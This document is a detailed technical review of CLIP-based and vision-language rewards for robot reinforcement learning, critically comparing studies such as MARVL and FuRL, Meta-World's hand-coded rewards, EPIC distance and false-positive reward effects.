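The base reward is either the potential $\Phi$ or its change since the last step, $\Delta\Phi$. The stated defaults are $\tau = 0.7$ and $k = 10$. These look too high for CLIP, whose cosine similarity for a matching image and caption is typically around 0.3. With a cosine of 0.3 to the goal and 0.8 to the first frame, $\Phi$ is −0.03 and the fraction is below 0.001. Unless the experiments used other settings or scaled the scores, the completion bonus contributed almost nothing. The defaults would suit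 the captioning version better, since two texts about the same scene usually have a much higher similarity.

*Reward-Zero* reports that adding this reward to PPO's dense reward led to faster convergence, smoother training and a higher success rate. The published comparison used ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot that has to walk to a target, and trained both agents for 2 million steps with the same PPO settings. The paper shows the results only as learning curves, without a table of final success rates or the number of seeds. The results support combining the two rewards, but the size and reliability of the improvement are uncertain.

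*MVR* tests a similar addition, although its score comes from a video model and several camera views. On Meta-World, over five seeds, adding the score to the dense reward raised success from 10% to 60% at pushing an object past a wall, but lowered it from 60% to 50% at pushing an object back. Success stayed at 20% for hammering and 100% for closing a faucet. When the same score was combined with a sparse reward instead of the dense one, hammering rose to 90% and pushing back fell to zero. Even with a dense reward to correct it, a visual score can evidently help a great deal on one task and not at all on another.

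### MARVL and the dense oracle

The boldest result for this approach is in *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds each. The paper reports that its agents matched an oracle trained on Meta-World's dense reward at Button Press and Window Close, and outperformed it at Push and Door Open. It also reports higher success and faster learning than FuRL on all eight tasks. The results are again learning curves, and an agent can beat a dense-reward oracle partly because the dense reward suited the learner poorly.

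In Zhou and colleagues' formula and settings, the language reward has a weight of 0.05 and is added to the sparse success reward. This suggests that the agents did not rely "solely on learned visual-semantic signals", although the paper says they did. The method also adds a good deal to the zero-shot CLIP score.

- **Fine-tuning.** Zhou and colleagues fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 on 500 simulator images that show the same scenes from several cameras. In the original embeddings, images clustered by camera angle more than by task. The training splits each image into a code for the scene and a code for the viewpoint, and only the scene code goes into the reward.
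- **Stages.** Each task becomes a sequence of short instructions, each with a target image. In the main experiments, people collected these images from the simulator. A language model and an image editor could also produce them, and the agents then learned at least as well, though less steadily.
- **Projection.** The method works like goal-baseline regularization, with "robot arm" as the baseline sentence, and applies the same idea to images. It keeps changes along the line from the starting frame to the target image and shrinks all others by 80%.
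- **Threshold.** The program records the scores from the first 10,000 steps and sets a threshold $\theta$ that 97% of them fall below. The reward is $1/(1+e^{-100(x-\theta)})$ for a score of $x$, so a score 0.02 above the threshold earns 0.88 and one 0.02 below it earns 0.12.

A zero-shot score could use the threshold and the text half of the projection, since neither requires images or labels from a person. It could not use fine-tuning on simulator images or target images taken from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues list strictly zero-shot use as future work.

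MARVL performed worse without the fine-tuning. Without the stages or the projection, the tested agents reached the same final success but learned much more slowly. Removing the threshold made learning slower and less stable, and performance collapsed on Button Press. The fine-tuned encoder also worked on a different simulated arm without further training, whereas the original CLIP encoder did much worse there. MARVL is therefore evidence that a CLIP-based reward can work well after adaptation and alongside a success test, but it provides little support for the claim that a sentence and an unmodified CLIP model can replace the dense reward.

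### Language rewards for pretraining only

An earlier approach uses the two rewards one after the other. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted three image-text and video-text scores, one of them CLIP-based, along expert episodes. All three were noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot progressed, so the researchers doubted that an agent could learn a task reliably from them. They instead used the scores to pretrain a robot arm on varied behavior, then trained it on each task with a dense hand-coded reward. RoboCLIP also trained on a similarity score before the true reward, but used the same task in both stages.

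During pretraining, the arm practiced in scenes with random objects and with textures taken from real videos. Each episode had a different instruction, such as picking up or lifting one of the objects. The reward was

$$r = 0.9\, r^{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\, r^{\text{language}}$$

The novelty reward comes from Plan2Explore, which trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. The language reward comes from R3M, a model trained on narrated videos of people. It scores how well an instruction describes the change from the first frame to the current one.

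The pretrained agents consistently learned new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch. Agents pretrained on novelty alone also beat agents starting from scratch on most tasks, and adding the language reward improved results on some tasks but not others. Adeniji and colleagues compared CLIP with R3M on only one task, picking up a cup, and CLIP worked reasonably well as a replacement. All results are averages over three seeds.

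A noisy CLIP reward does less harm in this arrangement because the agent ultimately optimizes the hand-coded dense reward. If the arm learns only to hover beside a cup from the CLIP reward, it has still learned to approach objects, and it can later learn to grasp the cup from the dense reward. However, the engineer still has to write the whole dense reward.

### Is it the language or the exploration?

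Any extra reward that varies with the image can speed up learning by making the agent move around more. An arm that leaves its starting position is more likely to touch a drawer handle, whatever made it move. To show that the sentence given to CLIP is responsible for the faster learning, a study needs a control that keeps the extra reward but removes the sentence's meaning. Several studies include a control close to this.

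| Control | What it removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues put random, untrained networks after LIV's encoders | The match between image and sentence | 24% success, against 28% with the real score |
| Fu and colleagues gave FuRL the text "None" | The instruction | Usually poor on the two tasks tested |
| Fu and colleagues trained FuRL without pretrained embeddings | Knowledge from pretraining | Worse than FuRL, better than the sparse reward alone |
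| Adeniji and colleagues used lines from Shakespeare as instructions | Any link to the task | About equal without the novelty reward, much worse with it |

The random networks are the most direct test of the plain LIV score, although Fu and colleagues do not present them as one. They scramble the two embeddings separately, which destroys the relation between them, but this changed the outcome in only about two of 50 runs. Both the plain and the scrambled scores did worse than no extra reward. The content of the LIV score therefore contributed almost nothing until FuRL corrected it.

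The results with "None" suggest that language matters within FuRL. On the same two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer, agents learned faster with more detailed instructions such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer". This effect probably comes from early training, when a good sentence may lead the arm to the right part of the scene. Because each task has one fixed sentence, the small network after the text encoder can learn to turn any sentence, even "None", into a useful embedding once it has successes to learn from.

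Without the novelty reward, prompts taken from *Hamlet* were about as useful as instructions to lift objects, so the benefit must have come from having varied rewards to pursue. With the novelty reward, which already supplied exploration, the relevant instructions were much better than the lines from *Hamlet*. This comparison used a single task, and Adeniji and colleagues describe the differences between prompting styles overall as not extreme.

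In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, on some tasks the larger model's preferences were no more accurate than chance, but agents using them still did slightly better than agents with the sparse reward alone. Some of the improvement on other tasks may therefore also be unrelated to the content of the preferences. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), two language-based rewards without protection against noise did worse than an exploration reward for novelty. Wrongly rewarding a failure hurt the agents more than failing to reward a success.

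The most informative missing control is a sensible sentence that describes a different task. An agent learning to open a drawer could receive the CLIP score for "Press a button from the top", with the same encoder, weight and number of steps. If it learned as fast as with the right sentence, the gain would come from exploration. Several wrong sentences would be better than one, because some, such as "Push and close a drawer", would work against the task. Replacing CLIP with an untrained encoder would then test whether pretraining matters.

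FuRL also needs a control for its second agent. Alternating between two agents raised success from 28% to 54%, but no experiment alternated between two agents that both had only the sparse reward. That pair might have done as well or better, since the plain LIV score lowered success when there was just one agent. *Reward-Zero* and *MARVL* report no wrong-sentence control for their trained agents.

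### Steps saved and time spent

Fewer steps do not always mean less training time. If a step normally takes time $c$ and the language reward adds $e$, the addition shortens training only if it saves more than this share of the steps:

$$\frac{e}{c + e}$$

By default, *Reward-Zero* computes its reward only every 25 steps. The table applies the paper's timings, 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP and 2 seconds for captioning, to a run of 2 million steps. It assumes the program scores one frame at a time and a step takes 5 milliseconds without the language reward.

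| Scoring method | Added time | Steps it must save |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, every step | 2.8 hours | 50% |
| CLIP, every 25 steps | 7 minutes | 4% |
| Captioning, every 25 steps | 44 hours | 94% |
| Captioning, every step | 46 days | 99.8% |

Scoring only some frames reduces CLIP's computation enough to make even a small gain worthwhile, although *Reward-Zero* found slightly lower final reward when it increased the interval between scored frames from 25 to 50 steps. The figures exclude rendering, which adds computation for an agent that reads the simulator's state but not for one that already learns from camera images.

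Fu and colleagues report that a FuRL run takes 3 hours when the policy uses state inputs and 6.5 hours when it uses images. MARVL takes about an hour per task, plus 2 hours of fine-tuning shared across all tasks. Neither paper gives the corresponding time without the language reward, so it is unclear how many hours, if any, the faster learning per step saves.

Pretraining takes the most computing time of the options. Adeniji and colleagues needed 20 to 24 hours per 100,000 steps of pretraining and 16 to 19 hours per 100,000 steps on the final task. At the midpoints of these ranges, 100,000 steps of pretraining must save about 126,000 steps of later training to make up for the time they take. Pretraining is unlikely to save that many steps on one task, but if ten tasks start from the same pretrained agent, it has to save only about 12,600 on each.

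## How strong were the hand-coded rewards?

An agent trained on a CLIP score can match one trained on a hand-coded reward because the CLIP score is good or because the hand-coded reward is bad. The learning curves look the same in both cases, so the strength of a claim of parity depends on how well the agent trained on the hand-coded reward performs.

### Inside a Meta-World reward

Yu and colleagues build most of Meta-World's dense rewards from a tolerance function $L$, which turns a distance $x$ into a number between 0 and 1. The value is 1 if $x$ is at most some small distance $b$. Beyond that it falls along a long-tailed curve, whose usual form is

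$$L(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 9\left(\frac{x-b}{m}\right)^2}$$

The margin $m$ is usually the distance at the start of the episode, and the 9 makes $L$ equal to 0.1 at one margin beyond $b$.

For reaching, the whole reward is $10L$, with $x$ as the gripper's distance from the target and $b$ set to 5 centimetres. If the gripper starts 30 centimetres away, the reward per step is 1.4 at that distance, 5 at 15 centimetres, 8 at 10 centimetres and 10 within 5 centimetres.

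Pushing a puck to a target has a more complicated reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1+A)\,K + A\,(1 + 5L) & \text{puck more than 5 cm from the target} \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$K$ is the caging term, which rises from 0 to 1 as the fingers surround the puck and close on it. $A$ is 1 if the robot has grasped the puck and 0 otherwise. $L$ now measures the puck's distance from the target. Before the grasp, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, all from $K$. The grasp doubles the contribution of $K$, adds 1 and switches on the distance term, which is worth up to 5.

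The success test for the same task checks only whether the puck is within 5 centimetres of the target. The dense reward has the same goal but also favors one way of reaching it. Suppose the puck started 25 centimetres from the target and is now 10 centimetres away. A robot that dragged it there in a perfect grasp earns 6.7 per step, while one that shoved it there with closed fingers earns at most 1, as if the puck had never moved. This is odd for a task called "push". Sweep Into has a similar reward, in which every term before success depends on caging the object. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that a grasping bonus had held back their reference agent.

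A failed policy can also earn a higher return than a successful one. In a 500-step episode, a robot that grasps the puck within 50 steps and then holds it 6 centimetres from the target collects more than 3,500, even though it fails the task. That is more than the 3,000 to 3,200 collected by a robot that succeeds by shoving the puck onto the target after 200 steps and leaving it there. Yu and colleagues added the separate success tests because reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is.

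### Two versions under one name

These formulas are Meta-World's second set of rewards, V2. The original set, V1, came from a single formula for picking up an object and placing it at a goal. It led the gripper through a fixed sequence: open above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and descend again. For other tasks, the developers removed the steps that the robot did not need. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), who include several of the benchmark's original developers, write in *Meta-World+* that optimizing such a reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate on some tasks. An agent trained on one of those rewards would be very easy for a CLIP-rewarded agent to match.

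After users reported problems, the developers rewrote the rewards. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) cites this rewrite as the reason its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper. The new rewards replaced the old ones without a clear version change, so later papers compared results from both sets as if they came from the same benchmark.

McLean and colleagues measured the effect of the reward version on several methods that train one agent on many tasks. They used ten seeds and kept everything else the same. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the methods.

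| Method | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

PaCo gained 47 percentage points on the ten tasks from the new reward alone. The reward version also changed which method looked best. Published figures put MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization on the ten tasks, at 88.7% against 71.8%, but MOORE had trained on V2 and Soft Modularization on V1. When both train on the same version, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points on V1 and by about 2 on V2. Small differences are weak evidence, because the same paper reports MOORE's result on the 50 tasks as 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another.

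The size of the effect depends on the learner. MAML, a method that learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either version. RL², another such method, did much worse with V1 than with V2, probably because it receives the raw rewards as part of its input. Agents that learn one task at a time, as in the CLIP studies, may be less sensitive than agents that learn 50 at once, because they don't have to handle differences in reward size between tasks. The CLIP studies came after the rewrite, so their reference agents probably used V2.

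V2 is a better reference than V1, and the single-task results are reassuring. Yu and colleagues found, with three seeds per task, that SAC could learn all 50 tasks to some degree and that PPO could solve a large majority. But the developers tuned V2 for PPO. They aimed for a high success rate within 20 million steps, and when PPO learned a task badly, they could add constraints to that task's reward until training improved. PPO eventually reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. A PPO agent trained for one million steps gets a twentieth of the 20 million steps the developers allowed, and an agent using another algorithm gets a reward tuned for PPO.

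### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Practitioners usually design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then tested whether a reward that works with one algorithm also works with another.

Their test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Its true performance is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

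Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by true performance. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, tau was 0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 expert-written rewards. The tau was −0.04 between PPO and DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 0.25 between PPO and A2C, the most similar pair. With one reward, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while A2C agents averaged 107 steps.

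Experts also wrote rewards that described the wrong task. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could. Of these, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. Since rewards add up, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, but 15 of them had discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

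These results come from a single gridworld, and a distance-based robot reward may transfer better between algorithms. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an expert's reward is the best one an agent could have learned from.

Other learned rewards have also beaten Meta-World's V2 rewards. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* compares its agents with agents trained on sparse and dense rewards, with five runs each. On the button-pressing task, its agents reached the best policy faster than those trained on the dense reward. *VITA* (2025) trained policies from stored expert demonstrations on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds. Its learned reward, from a model trained on real robot data, gave an average return of 0.815, compared with 0.779 for the dense reward. The gap is small, and the demonstrations already showed how to do each task,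 so the reward mattered less than it would for an agent learning from scratch. Neither method uses an unmodified CLIP score, but both results show that a learned reward can beat a dense reward without being near-perfect.

### How a reference agent ends up weak

A sparse reward is useless until the agent first reaches the goal. Suppose an untrained robot touches the puck in one episode out of ten, sends it in the right direction in a tenth of those, and leaves it at the target in a tenth of those. It then succeeds once in 1,000 episodes. A million steps make 2,000 episodes of 500 steps, so the chance that a run never earns a reward is

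$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14$$

About one run in seven would learn nothing. If the study averages five runs, the chance that at least one of them learns nothing is 52%. Adding a requirement that random behavior meets a tenth of the time, such as grasping the puck, raises the chance that a given run learns nothing from 14% to 82%. A text-based agent can beat the hand-coded reference just by moving towards the puck more often.

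A dense reward designed for an agent with access to the simulator's state can be less effective when the agent sees only camera images. The double pendulum's reward penalises velocity, which a single frame does not show, so the penalty is effectively noise for a policy that sees one frame at a time. In Meta-World's pushing task, the grasp term requires the gripper to be within 2 centimetres of the puck, a distance of between 4 and 5 pixels in a 224-pixel image covering a metre of table. With the puck 10 centimetres from the target, the reward jumps from at most 1 to more than 4 when the robot completes the grasp. An agent with exact coordinates can learn where this jump occurs much more easily than one that sees only the image.

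Reward size matters even when the images and exploration are the same. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best, but Meta-World's developers found that a maximum of 10 per step worked much better than a maximum of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so the return is about 1,000 for a solved V2 task, 120,000 for a solved V1 pick-and-place task, and 28 for a CLIP score of 0.28. A network that predicts returns has to fit very different numbers in each case, often with the same learning rate.

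SAC's bonus for random actions shows how this can favor one agent. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.1 per step, while the CLIP score is 0.28 at the goal and 0.24 elsewhere. The bonus is larger than the 0.04 difference the agent must learn from, so the agent keeps acting randomly. For a dense-reward agent that earns 10 per step at the goal, the same bonus only slightly encourages exploration. Lowering the bonus until the CLIP agent learns may leave the dense-reward agent exploring too little. Versions of SAC that adjust the bonus automatically reduce this problem, but they still use one learning rate for both agents. A fair comparison therefore requires more than using the same settings for every reward, and researchers would have to rescale the rewards or spend the same effort tuning each agent.

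### What the studies used

| Study | Hand-coded reference | Policy input | Learning settings for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues, manipulation | Sparse | Images | Same algorithm for every reward, no separate tuning reported |
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues, double pendulum | Dense | Images | The same, with a reward designed for state input |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | None | State | No reference agent |
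| Sontakke and colleagues, text tasks | None on the chart | State | No reference agent on the chart |
| Wang and colleagues | Sparse and dense | State | Shared by all agents |
| Fu and colleagues, FuRL | Sparse | State or images | Unclear |
| *Reward-Zero* | Dense | Unclear | Same PPO settings with and without the CLIP reward |
| Zhou and colleagues, MARVL | Dense | Unclear | Unclear |

The favorable results for CLIP-style rewards used alone come from comparisons with a sparse reward, a dense reward that may not have suited image input, or no hand-coded reward. MARVL's agents beat a dense-reward oracle, but one of those wins was on Push, where the dense reward gives no credit for moving the puck without grasping it. An agent with a sparse success reward and a useful visual hint can still learn to push the puck without a grasp.

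Weak hand-coded rewards cannot explain CLIP's unfavorable results, because a reward that trains agents badly should be easier to match. If Wang and colleagues had tuned their hand-coded rewards better, the CLIP agents could only have fallen further behind, although tuning those agents better might have narrowed the gap.

### When a sparse reward is the right comparison

A defender of the early results could reply that engineers often have only a sparse success reward. Writing a good dense reward for a new task can take days of trial and error, while a success test may take one line of code. If a one-sentence CLIP prompt works as well as that test, it is useful even if an expert could write a better reward.

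Current practice supports this reply. *π_RL* (2025) trains two robot policies on all 50 Meta-World tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The policies first learned from 2,500 demonstrations, then reached average success rates of 85.8% and 70.7% after reinforcement learning. Starting from demonstrations mostly removes the exploration problem, because a policy that already succeeds in one episode out of five has only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

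A sparse reward can also perform better. Booth and colleagues compared the 107 expert-written rewards and found that the best for both PPO and A2C was the true measure of performance, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Nearly all of their participants had included other terms.

The reply works best where a success test is hard to write or cannot run. In a simulator, checking that a puck is within 5 centimetres of its target is easier than setting up an image-text model, so replacing the check gains little. For folded cloth, or for a real table without position sensors, describing the goal in a sentence may take much less work than building a test. But replacing a success test is a smaller achievement than replacing a carefully shaped reward, so a defender who makes this reply has given up the stronger claim.

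### What a match supports

Without a hand-coded reward for comparison, even a 100% success rate shows only that the CLIP reward matches one on final success, not on speed. If the CLIP reward matches a sparse hand-coded reward, that shows a sentence can replace a success test on tasks where the agent can find the goal by exploring. Beating a sparse reward suggests that the CLIP reward helped the agent find the goal, though a dense hand-coded reward might have helped more.

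A CLIP reward that matches a dense reward supports the full parity claim only if the dense-reward agent solves the task. If both agents succeed 30% of the time, the hand-coded reward may be poor. Both agents also need the same tuning effort, and the researchers should state which version of the reward they used. No study in the table reports that a zero-shot CLIP score matched a dense reward on a robot arm, even under looser conditions.

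## Does correlation with the true reward predict learning?

A high correlation between the CLIP score and the true reward may not predict learning, because correlation is an average over a sample of states, while a trained agent seeks out the states with the highest scores, some of which may be errors. Supporters of CLIP rewards often cite a high correlation, while critics cite agents that failed to learn from the score. Rocamonde and colleagues report high correlation on CartPole and MountainCar, and write that, for tasks with a clear goal state, the quality of the best policy under a CLIP reward "depends entirely" on this correlation. If that were true, a researcher could judge a reward in minutes without training an agent.

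### EPIC distance

In episodes of fixed length, two rewards can differ in scale, by a constant or by a potential-based shaping term and still have the same best policy. EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2021, ignores all of these differences. The calculation starts by converting each reward $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

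The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for random states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. If someone had added a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the terms in brackets would cancel it. The distance between two rewards is then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between their standard forms over a sample of transitions. $D$ is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

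For goal tasks the formula becomes much simpler. The true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, so it depends only on the state $s'$ in which the agent arrives, as does the CLIP score. If $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, the standard form is

$$C(R)(s') = R(s') + \gamma\bar{R} - \bar{R} - \gamma\bar{R} = R(s') - \bar{R}$$

Subtracting a constant does not affect a correlation, so $D$ depends only on the correlation between the raw score and the goal label.

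Let $X$ be the score and $Y$ the label, and let $p$ be the share of goal states in the sample. Goal states have an average score of $m_1$ and other states an average of $m_0$. The covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = p\,m_1 - p\,\big[p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\big] = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 label is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

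$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma_X}$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the score over the whole sample. Rocamonde and colleagues reach the same formula in their proof, although the lemma they print above it leaves out the division that turns two sums into averages.

### The same reward with different correlations

The share of goal states, $p$, depends on which states the researcher collected and not on the reward. Suppose goal states score 0.02 higher on average than other states, and scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance of all scores together is then $0.01^2 + p(1-p) \cdot 0.02^2$, which gives these results:

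| Goal states in the sample | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.68 |

The reward is the same in every row, but a researcher who sampled evenly from successes and failures would call it good, while one who sampled from an untrained agent's attempts would find it barely better than noise. EPIC distances from different tasks or papers are therefore comparable only if the samples are similar.

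For CartPole and MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues sampled states uniformly. For the kneeling humanoid, they took frames from every saved checkpoint of one training run, and one author labeled each frame as kneeling or not. They evaluated every CLIP model on the same frames, so differences in $p$ cannot explain the ranking.

However, the run that produced these frames used the largest model's score. An agent trained on a smaller model's score would have moved towards whatever poses that model overrates, and the sample may contain few such poses. The measured distance could therefore make the small models look closer to success than they were. This may partly explain why EPIC distance improved smoothly with model size while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%.

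### Why optimization is harsher than correlation

An agent can fail completely with a reward that correlates almost perfectly with the true one. Suppose 500 goal states all score 0.28, and of 500 other states, 499 score 0.26 and one scores 0.30. The correlation is 0.99, but if the agent can stay in the state that scores 0.30, the best policy under this reward is to go there and never visit the goal.

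A low correlation can also be harmless. Suppose 2% of the states are goal states, which all score 0.28, and the other states' scores are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.27. The correlation is only 0.26, yet the best policy is to go to the goal and stay there. Dense hand-coded rewards often have this pattern because they give different amounts of partial credit to states labelled 0. The claim that the best policy depends entirely on the correlation is therefore wrong for both high and low correlations.

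Random noise is enough to create overrated states. In the earlier example, goal states score 0.02 higher on average than non-goal states. With independent, normally distributed noise, about 2,300 of 100,000 non-goal states score higher than a typical goal state. The highest-scoring one is about 0.044 above the non-goal average, more than twice the advantage of a typical goal state. Among 10 million states, the number of steps in one humanoid run, the highest score would be about 0.053 above that average.

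Noise also raises the scores of some goal states, so whether the top-scoring frame is a real success depends on how many goal states the agent has seen. The highest-scoring of 10 goal states would be about 0.035 above the non-goal average, and the highest of 2,000 about 0.054. If the agent has also seen 100,000 non-goal states, the top-scoring frame is probably a non-goal state when there are 10 goal states and a real success when there are 2,000. Successes are rarest early in training, when the agent most needs a reliable reward.

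Real errors are correlated because neighboring frames look alike, so there are fewer separate errors to find, but each covers a larger region in which the agent can settle. In the FuRL experiments, the agent whose gripper hovered beside the door had probably found such a region. Rocamonde and colleagues list robustness to this kind of optimization as a question for future work.

### Scores along expert trajectories

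A common check that needs no labels is to plot the score over a successful attempt. If the score tracks progress, the curve should rise. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted the score from LIV, the robot-control model also used in FuRL, while an expert policy opened a door in Meta-World. The curve partly followed the expert's progress but was noisy. They then trained agents on this score for five tasks: opening a door, and opening and closing a drawer and a window. Over five seeds, the agents had no meaningful success.

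Agents also failed when the researchers used the score only to compare attempts. The researchers added up the scores over 50-step segments, treated the segment with the higher total as better, and trained a reward network on these preferences, which they then used to train the agents. In the paper's printed formula, the segment with the lower total is the preferred one. This is probably a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the result would not be evidence about LIV.

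Ghosh and colleagues then adapted the score with a method called PrefVLM. They added a small trainable layer after each of LIV's encoders and trained both layers on human preferences between segments. The layers also learned to predict the robot's action from two consecutive frames. In plots averaged over five expert trajectories, for opening a door and closing a drawer, the adapted score was higher towards the end of the task and no longer dropped abruptly. Agents trained with the full method on 1,000 human labels matched a standard preference method that used 2,000.

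The curves and the success rates improved together, but the better curves cannot fully explain the higher success rates, because the agents learned from a separate reward network trained partly on the human labels.

Another of their experiments had a problem that a plot made at the start would not have revealed, so a check before training may not be enough. Without the action-prediction part, the success rate rose at first and later fell. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the human labels came from early, poor attempts, and that the adapted score became unreliable as the agent improved and reached different states.

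Luu and colleagues plotted three rewards along expert attempts at Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Soccer. The CLIP score was generally noisy and followed progress poorly. The other two rewards came from networks, one trained on a larger model's preferences and the other on its ratings, and both rose as the expert progressed. The rating network's reward followed progress more closely, with less noise, and agents trained on it usually did best. On Drawer Open, however, the two networks trained agents about equally well, so smoothing a reward that already rises with progress may help little.

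A rising curve is weak evidence that a reward will work, because an expert trajectory contains no failures. A score that only increased with time would pass this test. A score that tracked the arm's position but not the drawer's might also pass, since an expert's arm moves predictably. *Reward-Zero*'s completion test has the same limitation. RoboCLIP's correlation grid did include poor attempts, but it used only ten videos per task.

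### Two offline tests that disagree

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested rewards on poor and expert attempts. They wanted to find which training objective produces the best reward model when the starting model and data stay the same. They fine-tuned the base version of SigLIP2 on 132 expert trajectories from Meta-World, with three camera views of each, and kept button pressing, drawer opening and door opening for testing.

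The test on poor attempts used 10,000 pairs of frames per task, collected from random and suboptimal behavior. A model is right if it gives the higher score to the frame with the higher hand-coded reward, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The test on expert attempts used 50 trajectories per task and measured how well the order of the scores matched the order of the frames in time. This rank correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

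The table includes SigLIP2 without fine-tuning and two of the six objectives. One is the triplet objective, a ranking loss like FuRL's, which trains the model to score later frames higher than earlier ones. The other is the objective used to train LIV. The single-task rows use the average score over the three cameras.

| Model | Task | Pairs ordered correctly | Rank correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|
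| SigLIP2, not fine-tuned | Average | 47% | −0.18 |
| SigLIP2, not fine-tuned | Button | 41% | −0.56 |
| Triplet objective | Average | 69% | 0.63 |
| Triplet objective | Door | 65% | 0.07 |
| LIV objective | Drawer | 48% | 0.80 |

The untuned model is the only zero-shot reward in this comparison, and it did slightly worse than guessing. On the button task, its score tended to fall as the expert got closer to success, so an agent maximizing it would probably learn to avoid the button. For the drawer, the rank correlation was −0.57 from one camera view and 0.20 from another.

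Fine-tuning the same small model with the same prompts worked much better, so the model evidently had enough capacity to produce a more useful score. It is reasonable to object that the model was small and that its prompts were instructions such as "press the button" instead of descriptions of the finished state, but neither objection explains the improvement from fine-tuning.

The same reward can do well on one test and badly on the other. With the LIV objective, the score rose steadily as an expert opened the drawer, but it ordered pairs of frames from poor attempts no better than chance. On the door task, the triplet objective ordered 65% of the pairs correctly, but its score hardly rose along expert attempts.

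The expert test also somewhat favors the triplet objective, because it measures whether the score increases over time, which is what that objective trains the score to do. Testing on new tasks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Roy and colleagues sensibly argue that a useful reward should do well on both tests, but they trained no agents, so their results cannot show which test better predicts learning.

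### False positive rewards

A false positive reward is given for behavior that does not fulfill the instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* measured how much such errors matter in three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; and Minigrid, in which the agent visits objects in a given order. The rewards came from CLIP models fine-tuned on expert play, so they were not zero-shot.

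To test the reward models, the researchers reversed the frames of an episode, added "do not" to the instruction, or swapped the order of two subtasks. The episode and instruction no longer matched, but the models still gave these pairs high scores, even though the fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as negative examples.

The next table compares the single-frame CLIP reward's precision on test examples with how well agents learned. Precision is the share of rewarded examples that should have been rewarded. The last three columns give a score that combines success rates over all subtasks. All agents used PPO.

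| Game | Precision | With CLIP reward | PPO alone | With novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 0.98 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.174 |
| Minigrid | 0.70 | 12.4 | 24.9 | 55.5 |

In Crafter, only 2% of the rewards on the test examples were wrong, but adding the CLIP reward cut the agent's score by 44%. The paper attributes the drop to frequent false positives when the agent reached situations unlike the test examples.

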